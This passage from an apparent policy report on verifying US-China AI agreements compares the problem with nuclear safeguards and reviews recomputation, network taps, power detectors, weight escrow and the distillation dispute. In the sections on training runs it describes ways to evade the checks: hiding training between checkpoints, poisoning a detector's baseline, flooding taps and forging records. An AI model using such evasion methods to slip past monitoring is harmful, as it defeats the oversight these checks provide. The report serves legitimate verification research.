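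Finding the innocent explanation can take years. Lyman reports that the gap at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside its equipment, but its instruments could measure such residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the gap public, then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

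Material can also go missing without anybody taking it. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed the discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began and before any safety system had indicated it. They were right that plutonium was missing, but it was still on the plant's premises.

### North Korea's plutonium

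North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. Officials said the country had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) describes how the inspectors' samples contradicted this account.

Some of the samples came from the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle fresh plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium showed roughly when the technicians had purified the plutonium. The results suggested that they had done this on separate occasions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium from the waste also had a different mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) from the plutonium North Korea had declared, although both should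 have come from the same rods. The fuel seemed to have spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had produced more plutonium.

The samples could not show how much extra plutonium there was. If it came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, it would amount to a few tens of grams at most. If it came from more rods taken from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, it could be several kilograms. Using intelligence as well as the inspectors' findings, Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that estimates of this kind might be too high, because nobody wanted to underestimate.

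North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for variations in how the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this account could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box results.

Checking more nuclear waste might have shown how much plutonium was missing. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared and had camouflaged. North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to visit any site, but it now refused access to these two, calling them military. The IAEA's board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to Fischer's *The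 DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). The board still did not know whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms, but it did know that the samples contradicted North Korea's declaration and that North Korea would not allow the next check.

The reactor's fuel was another record of its past operation. Inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core to find out whether the fuel had been there since 1986. In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly that the inspectors lost the chance, and a deal with the United States that October postponed the question for years.

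### South Africa's uranium

South Africa enriched uranium at its two plants without IAEA inspections until it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then had to judge whether its declaration covered everything those plants had ever made. They did not know that some of the uranium came from nuclear weapons that South Africa had secretly built and dismantled.

For each plant, the inspectors compared the amount of uranium-235 (the isotope that weapons need) in the material that went in with the amount in everything that came out. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) acknowledged that the amounts did not match at either plant. The agency has not published the size of either gap, but it suggested that the gaps arose because managers had carefully tracked the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal system for checking their measurements of depleted uranium,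 the low-value leftover that made up much of the total.

South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot plant, which had made the weapons material. The IAEA welcomed them but said they were not enough. South Africa then added accounting records for both plants, a history of its uranium flows and imports, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The inspectors compared these with registers of what had entered and left the pilot plant and with records of which parts had been working. They also analysed many samples of the plant's uranium. The records agreed with one another and with the declared production. A forger would have had to make 15 years of figures, kept for different purposes, consistent with one another.

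The gap at the pilot plant shrank as the inspectors continued their work. By September 1993 they had made 22 missions to South Africa and examined many thousands of its records. Given the uncertainties in the old data, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium-235 balanced. The discrepancy at the other plant was still unresolved, but that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium, and the agency had given it lower priority.

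Part of the difficulty was that the pilot plant had worked badly. It made less weapon-grade uranium than expected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). An outsider who estimated its output from its design would have concluded that South Africa was hiding uranium that never existed. Someone who estimates the size of a training run from the number of chips and an assumed speed could make the same mistake.

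### Cooperation or measurement

One reading of the two cases is that cooperation, not measurement, made the difference. South Africa's measurements were poor, but its main discrepancy shrank until the IAEA could accept it, and the agency praised the country's "extensive co-operation". The tests on North Korea's plutonium were good enough to date its work to particular years, but that dispute stayed open.

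But North Korea also cooperated at first. Its technicians improvised a way to sample highly radioactive waste for the inspectors, and some received excessive doses of radiation, according to North Korean officials. Without samples from inside the plant, the IAEA would have had much less reason to doubt the 100-gram figure.

South Africa was less open than its reputation suggests. It withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers and did not disclose its weapons programme until March 1993. In 1992 it let inspectors visit a building in the Kalahari Desert and told them the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site, where South Africa had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. Its uranium declaration remained credible after it disclosed the programme because inspectors had checked the declaration against records and samples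 instead of relying on what officials told them.

So the claim is half right. Inspectors needed a country's cooperation to get the evidence that would settle the dispute, but cooperating did not guarantee that the evidence would clear it. If North Korea had opened the waste sites, new samples might well have proved that it had lied. The two countries also had different incentives, since South Africa had already given up its weapons and had little to lose from an accurate count, while North Korea probably had a good deal to hide. Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of having nothing left to hide.

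South Africa's records also survived partly by luck. Safeguards agreements required plants to keep them for only five years, and according to a training lecture from PNNL, an American national laboratory, the whole check on past production was possible because South Africa had kept 15 years' worth. An AI agreement that asked states to declare past training runs would have the same weakness if developers had already deleted their logs. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to start preserving logs and electricity data before the first declarations were due.

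A refusal to hand over those logs would be harder to interpret than North Korea's refusal to open its waste sites. North Korea refused after samples had contradicted its declaration. An AI developer might refuse at the outset because it wants to protect its trade secrets, and an honest developer would have that reason as much as a dishonest one.

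## Checking a disputed training run without exposing its secrets

A developer that has stayed under a limit could usually prove it by handing over its training code, data, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The rival could then repeat the run and check whether it produces the declared result, but could also use the same files to build the model for itself.

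Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that monitoring needs "filterability". The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore the other information isn't enough. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole treaty could do this against a hostile state.

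Better monitoring can also make it easier for rivals to spy. The timing of routine compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs big experiments, and patterns of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Analysts with better AI could later extract more from the same reports. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states that fear spying restrict their data, the other side becomes less sure of their compliance and demands more access, and the fear grows. The theorists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict between monitoring and secrecy as a reason arms control is rare.

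### Repeating part of the run

Several research groups propose recomputation, which means running part of a declared workload again to see whether it gives the declared result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how two hostile states could do this with existing chips. Cankaya traces how the system handles a single request to a finished model, while *SciCheck* (2026) gives a procedure for checking training.

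During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends the rival a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The rival learns nothing about the weights, but the developer can no longer swap in a different checkpoint unnoticed. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers also commit to their data, model design and initial weights before training starts. Otherwise a developer could begin with a half-trained model and declare only the second half of the work.

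The rival chooses which segments to check at random, and only after it has the hashes. A developer that knew the choice in advance would need to be honest only about those segments. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which declared 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, divided its run into 5,000 segments. If it falsified 5% of them, checking 60 would expose at least one about 95% of the time. Those 60 segments make up 1.2% of the run, which 64 H100s could repeat in under five days at 40% utilisation.

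A cleverer cheat would put all its undeclared training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Only one segment in 5,000 would be false, and 60 random checks would find it about 1% of the time. The timing might still reveal it. The declared segments took about four minutes each, so if the developer had secretly trained on another trillion tokens with the same chips, the rival would have waited a week for one hash. If the extra training took place on other chips, the timing could look normal. The checking computers would then have to compare every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for a segment in which the weights moved unusually far.

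The developer also needs somewhere safe to send the chosen checkpoints, data and code. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. So in Cankaya's design, each state uses its own computers in an isolated room inside the accused state's data centre. Both sets of computers receive the same files and repeat the same work, and a result leaves the room only if it is the same on both. Glass splitters in the fibre-optic cables let the accused state see everything the rival's machines send out, and inspectors can check a splitter with a microscope. The rival could still leak one bit (a single yes or no) each time it made its machines fail on purpose, so the two states would agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

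Even an honest segment may not repeat exactly, because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *SciCheck* measures the gap between the recomputed weights and the declared ones, then divides it by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the two versions ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.2%. To set the tolerance, the checker repeats honest segments of a separate run, takes the largest error and multiplies it by a safety margin. If the error in even one chosen segment exceeds the tolerance, the checker can reject the declaration. Choosing the margin means trading off missed cheats against false alarms, as the IAEA does when it sets its alarm threshold.

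Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by making their chips give identical results every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. It is harder to do with one common way of splitting larger models between chips, where the existing settings for repeatable results cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Repeating a finished model's answers is easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that most Nvidia set-ups can do this exactly, without slowing down, if the operator records the chip type, weights, software and how the work was divided. Spot checks would then need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the operation. This could help check the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but not the updates to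 its weights.

If everything matches, Cankaya's system might release only a list of the hashes it checked. A developer that cannot produce a file matching its hash fails outright, even if it has only lost its records. If the file matches but the recomputed result does not, the developer may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants the parties to learn beforehand which faults are common and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of cheating or technical error. The paper does not specify those checks, partly because the choice is political.

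Matching alone can't settle some questions, such as whether a piece of code merges two models. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads the private files inside a protected area of a processor and answers the verifier's true-or-false questions. A limit on questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill about a trillion bits, so nobody could steal them this way. But 80 bits could convey eight settings from a training recipe to about three digits each, and further sessions could reveal more.

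*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the same kind of protected processor to let customers check that a company has fine-tuned a model as promised. Customers may be willing to trust the chip's manufacturer, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would, because a manufacturer may be unable to resist pressure from its own government or foreign ones.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would replace the shared room with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They estimate the proof would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models. It therefore could not have settled the arguments over DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3, which are both mixture-of-experts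 models.

### Taps, power meters and attestation

Recomputation tests the work a developer has declared. To find out whether the same chips also did other work, the rival needs evidence from a source other than the developer.

One source of evidence is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world and sending the rival hashes of all the traffic. The hashes would help the rival check whether the developer's record of that traffic is complete and unaltered. Rerunning the declared work can then test whether it explains the traffic. These taps do not capture traffic between chips inside the data centre, and guards would still have to look for hidden radios and cables.

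Power measurements can support the claim that chips were running finished models rather than training new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. Kimpson then tried disguising forbidden training in five ways, and the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When Kimpson hid training in short bursts between permitted tasks, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

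The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but if every chip in a 2,048-chip cluster set off alarms that often, inspectors would have to deal with about 230 an hour. More seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the initial recordings of "permitted" work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any warning.

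Energy use is a rougher guide to the number of FLOP, because some calculations need more energy per operation than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) describes how recomputation can reduce the uncertainty. The rival repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used. It cannot repeat hidden work, so it has to allow for the possibility that a cheat chose calculations that need unusually little energy per operation.

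Attestation is a signed report from the hardware, used as evidence that a particular chip has loaded a particular program or model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious design, which adds a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that could count FLOP and avoid counting the same work twice. This would address a disputed total most directly, but both sides would have to trust the processor. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports.

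Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* avoids much of the analysis by restricting what the chips can do. Operators would divide the chips into small groups and cap the traffic in and out of each group at a level sufficient for running finished models but too low for frontier training. A router would send users' requests to groups at random, to make it harder to spread a training run across them. This could support a claim that no large training run took place, but it would not help a developer that had trained legally and needed to prove the size of its run.

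### What could work now

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 compare these methods. All three conclude that recomputation isn't ready for use between rival states, but they assess different things, so their estimates are not exactly comparable.

| Report | Usable now | Needs more work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Security features in chips, network taps, and power sensors combined with recomputation |
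| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, to share knowledge or chips | Rules on computing in data centres, which five years of serious effort could make verifiable |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Recomputation in a data centre that both sides trust, and tamper-proof monitors for chips |

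The first report, by researchers from RAND and two other institutions, describes its methods as six "largely independent" layers, three technical and three that rely on people. The researchers expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep it secret.

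A strong layer can make up for another's weakness. A whistleblower might reveal a data centre that no sensor covers, and recomputation could test the whistleblower's claim without relying on their honesty. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time. False alarms also add up: if each layer wrongly flagged an honest state 5% of the time, at least one would do so about 14% of the time.

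Under the Oxford report's plan for data centres, engineers would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware, and both sides would check a separate data centre that could repeat private computations. MIRI's researchers call such a shared facility "a tall order" and suggest that physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI's *Summary* says inspections could begin almost immediately. But this worsens Daley's problem, because the method ready soonest puts a rival's inspectors inside the building.

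The MIRI researchers identify some less intrusive options that could be ready early. They think engineers could make minor changes to existing technology to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, without seeing any code. They also estimate that one version of a separate monitoring processor would take less than two years to design and test.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its published measurements so far cover parts of that system, including how long it takes to prove that a computer's memory is empty.

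Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that one server could hash traffic on a 400-gigabit-a-second link as fast as it arrived, as long as the packets were at least 1,500 bytes. It could not keep up with packets of 64 to 512 bytes, so an operator might be able to overwhelm the tap by sending many small ones. A specialised network processor reached only 162 gigabits a second. New data centres are starting to use links of 1,600 gigabits a second, and Amodo's approach would need a separate server for every link.

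The test also exposed a possible security problem. The hash functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets need a secret key. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. In Cankaya's design, the developer repeats the hashing to check that the tap leaks nothing, so the developer would need the key and might be able to use it to forge a matching record.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing a complete verification system against attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs its normal work on them. The system is meant to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's security team decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan first. The team and Lucid have agreed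 to publish failures as well as successes.

Lucid's figures are targets, not results. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. In the invented dispute, that would put the rival's estimate between 7.6 × 10²³ and 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, below the limit of 10²⁴. Lucid allows 18 months for the project and acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It says the project will not produce "a treaty-grade verification stack".

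Amodo's assessment of the field also suggests that a working system is some way off. *Fides*, an open-source test system, reports that Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering work needed for recomputation with network taps. Only four were active, seven were not on track, and six had not started. According to Lucid, the work not yet started includes independent attempts to defeat recomputation.

### Disputes that better checks would leave open

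None of these instruments would help at a site the rival does not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

Recomputation also cannot resolve a disagreement over what an unclear rule means. If a developer had calculated some intermediate results twice to save memory, and two governments disagreed about whether to count the repeated calculations, rerunning the training would confirm each government's total under its own reading of the rule.

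Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, since engineers can calculate the chance of missing a violation but not whether it is low enough. Checking 60 segments leaves about a 5% chance of missing a developer that falsified one segment in twenty, and checking 90 reduces that to 1%. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement could present every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it, and suggests that rivals test the instruments together before their negotiating positions harden.

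## Disputes over who holds a model's weights

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for days or weeks, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. Copying the finished weights takes only a cable or a drive. A trillion-parameter model stored in an 8-bit format fills one terabyte, which could cross a 400-gigabit-a-second link in 20 seconds or fit on a single solid-state drive. To check declarations about weights, rivals would need rules on who controls them, with records of where the weights have been and who had access.

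### Five claims about custody

The easiest claim to check is that a particular server runs a particular model. Amodo gives the example of a company that wants to show that the model it uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests. An inspector can send the same questions to the server and to a reference copy of the model, then compare the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a protected area of the processor to confirm that the weights being tested are the ones in use, but warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Both checks cover only the server being inspected, at the time of the inspection.

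To check a claim that the weights have not changed, inspectors can compare a hash from the day of the declaration with one from a year later. A hash is much less useful for finding copies elsewhere. A search of a suspect's drives for the original hash would miss a copy with one parameter in a trillion changed, even though that copy would behave almost exactly like the original.

A state might also claim that nobody has opened the store where it keeps a model. It could encrypt the weights, disconnect the drives from any network, and lock them in a room with seals and cameras. Software can log each access and put a hash of the previous entry into every new one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. But an administrator who bypasses the logging software leaves no entry.

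Rivals can guard encrypted weights together by splitting the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The parties' software draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with every step. The first party receives the line's height after one step (10), the second its height after two (13), and the third its height after three (16). Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can start at any height. Real systems apply the same idea to enormous numbers. Splitting the key does not protect copies made before the weights were encrypted, and once the parties recover the key to run the model, the weights sit unencrypted in a computer's memory.

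A model's weights can't be locked in storage while the model is in use, but its owner can limit the traffic leaving the building. At a cap of one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to send out, while the servers could still send users about 31,000 tokens of text a second. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights, and the cap would not stop an employee from carrying them out on a drive.

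The last two claims are that the owner has deleted all copies of a model and that nobody ever made an unauthorised one. Engineers can prove a deletion on one machine with a method called proof of secure erasure, which Amodo is among the firms developing. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the machine's memory, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so an owner who had kept some of the weights would have had to leave out some of the data. As with a register of chips, 300 random checks would usually expose a gap of 1%. The verifier also has to know the memory's true size, cut the machine off from other storage and insist on quick answers, or the owner could keep the missing data somewhere else. The method covers only one memory, so another copy could still exist in a different building or country.

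Inspecting known sites can uncover a hidden copy of a model's weights, but it cannot prove that none exists, because a copy could be on a single drive somewhere else. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a hidden copy exists, and a 40% chance that a search of the known sites would find it if it did. If inspectors find nothing, the rival's estimate should fall only to about 20%. If the rival believes that any hidden copy must be somewhere else, the estimate should stay at 30%.

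The claim that no copy was ever made is even harder to verify, because it also covers copies that somebody made and later destroyed. It is never literally true, since every server that runs a model loads a copy and developers keep backups. A workable version would be that no copy ever left a set of declared locations. To support that claim, inspectors would have to monitor those locations continuously, starting before training ends.

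### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of this kind continuity of knowledge. Seals show them whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors lose continuity when monitoring stops for so long that they can no longer verify an item's movement, storage or condition, as Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains.

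Under the nuclear deal that Iran made with six world powers in 2015, the IAEA monitored the workshops where Iran built centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 but let the agency's cameras keep running. The recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal so that inspectors could reconstruct events if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged cameras and destroyed data. The agency could not install replacements until December, and it was uncertain whether the workshop had produced anything in the meantime.

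In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove monitoring equipment, and inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency could no longer have full confidence that Iran would declare every centrifuge it had made since February 2021. If inspectors reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks, they might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings.

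It did not go back. In September, more than 12 weeks later, the IAEA's next report under the same title set out what a repair would require. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to apply extra measures and establish that the sealed recordings were complete. Even if all of that went well, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

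The agency could still report on the places it visited. On 22 August inspectors verified 36.5 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% at a storage site, and on 31 August they found 46 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, enriching uranium at the main plant in Natanz. But they could not tell how many more centrifuges the workshops had built or where Iran kept them. Three years later the agency concluded that it would never restore its knowledge of the centrifuge stocks, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

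A separate gap, in the record of the uranium itself, opened when Iran shut inspectors out after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that in November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". He was not accusing Iran of diverting uranium. Inspectors with a gap in their record of a model's weights could likewise honestly say only that they cannot rule out diversion.

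Inspectors of model weights could allow only shorter gaps in monitoring than nuclear inspectors can, because weights, unlike centrifuges, can be copied. If a workshop can build ten centrifuges a day, a four-week gap hides at most 280 of them. A 20-second gap could hide a copy of the weights, and its holder could make any number of others. After a gap, nuclear inspectors can recount centrifuges or weigh uranium to check whether any has been stolen. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place with the same hash, so checking it would not reveal the theft.

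A stolen model does lose value as newer ones overtake it, and its holder needs chips to run it. But the terabyte model would fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each, which could sit in a site far too small for satellites to pick out. Chip monitoring would do more to stop a state from serving a hidden copy to millions of users than from keeping one for its own hackers or weapons designers.

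### Putting weights in escrow

A state could place its model's weights in escrow, with a third party holding them until both sides had met agreed conditions. Few researchers have published proposals for rival states to do this or to hold weights jointly. Most work on verification starts with chips and training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines three goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests use the real model. It lists protecting weights from theft among the tasks that must start early, and suggests keeping them in one secure data centre so that inspectors could watch everything the model does there. None of Amodo's three sample claims is about copies of weights.

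The tools described above would be enough for a simple scheme. Suppose two states agree to stop using a model. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to a third country, and the two states and the host each receive a share of the key. The rival can then be fairly confident that nobody is using that copy, but not that no other copies exist.

The scheme would also give the owner a reason to keep another copy. If opening the store took all three shares, the rival could refuse forever, and a hidden backup would be an easy way for the owner to guard against that. If any two shares were enough, the owner and the host could take the model out without the rival's agreement, or the rival and the host could take it for themselves, so both sides would have to trust the host.

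Escrow looks more promising as a way to preserve evidence. If one state later accused another of building on a forbidden or stolen model, inspectors could compare the accused state's weights with the sealed original, even if other copies of the original existed.

### The distillation dispute

A company can gain some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, restrict using their models' output to train competing models, according to a Reuters investigation in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

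On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from.

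The agencies listed the American models that each company had used. These lists give the agencies' findings without the records behind them, and the dates in at least one may not fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the original R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, but a joint inquiry would need to know when each exchange took place.

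Anthropic had given more detail about its own evidence in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had traced the exchanges to the companies through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If accurate, this is strong evidence about who was querying Claude, but Anthropic made the accusation and also holds the logs.

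Other warning signs include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limit, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These signs are weaker because an honest business with automated agents might show both. The agencies advise providers to give suspected accounts subtly altered answers, but TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a customer flagged by mistake would have no way of knowing.

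China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, said American companies "extensively distill Chinese models", and objected to geographical restrictions in American user agreements, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It offered to discuss AI through the planned intergovernmental dialogue but threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

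The ministry argued both that the accusation was false and that the conduct was normal. The second argument has some support, since Elon Musk has testified that SpaceXAI distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. But that argument concerns what the rule should be and would not refute evidence of fraudulent accounts.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had given a more specific answer in July, when the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. He said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute also thought two weeks was too short. If Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable, this is a good reply to the claim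 that K3 is mainly a copy of it. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training, or had learned from older Claude models.

Users shared a screenshot in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published an analysis showing that it did so in a significant share of answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it does not show who collected the text or how much there was. Some could have come from public web pages. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers stressed the lack of evidence for the White House's claim.

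It is also unclear how much distillation contributed. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using for V3. But small data sets can matter late in training. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers in Shanghai used answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

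### What a joint finding would need

Distillation and the theft of weights would leave different evidence. A thief has to copy out a very large file, which may leave traces in access logs or network traffic, or signs that stolen passwords were used. The stolen weights would match the original's almost one for one, and ordinary fine-tuning would change them only slightly. A distilled model starts from its own initial weights and may have a different design, so its weights would not match. Evidence of distillation would instead be in the request logs of the original model's provider and the training data of the distilled model's developer.

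Security measures against weight theft do little to prevent distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint produced 1,000 tokens, the text would come to about 64 gigabytes. Under the traffic cap that stretched the transfer of the terabyte of weights to 93 days, sending out all of that text would take six days.

The Straits Times noted that before the two governments could reach a joint finding on distillation, they would have to agree on which kinds are improper and how to gather and confirm evidence. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a hard case in which a developer uses GPT's output to train a small model that cleans up documents, then uses that model to prepare the training data for a much larger one. It is unclear whether the large model is distilled from GPT.

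The two countries have some room for talks on a definition. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials, meeting their American counterparts in Chengdu in July, said they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks future meetings of the US-China dialogue could take up distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

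With a definition in place, the inquiry would need records from both sides. The American provider's logs can show which answers went to which accounts, but only the Chinese developer's training data can show whether the developer trained on those answers. Because the logs contain other customers' requests and the training data is a trade secret, the two sides could compare them in an isolated room like the one proposed for recomputation and release only the number of matches. Comparing hashes would find exact copies, but finding answers that the developer had translated or reworded would take a looser comparison. That would also produce false matches, so the parties would have to agree beforehand how many matches counted as proof.

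The accused developer might hand over a cleaned-up data set. Investigators could use recomputation to test whether the declared data produced the model, but they would need documents or witnesses to show whether the Chinese government had known.

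## Joint commissions: settling disputes by consultation

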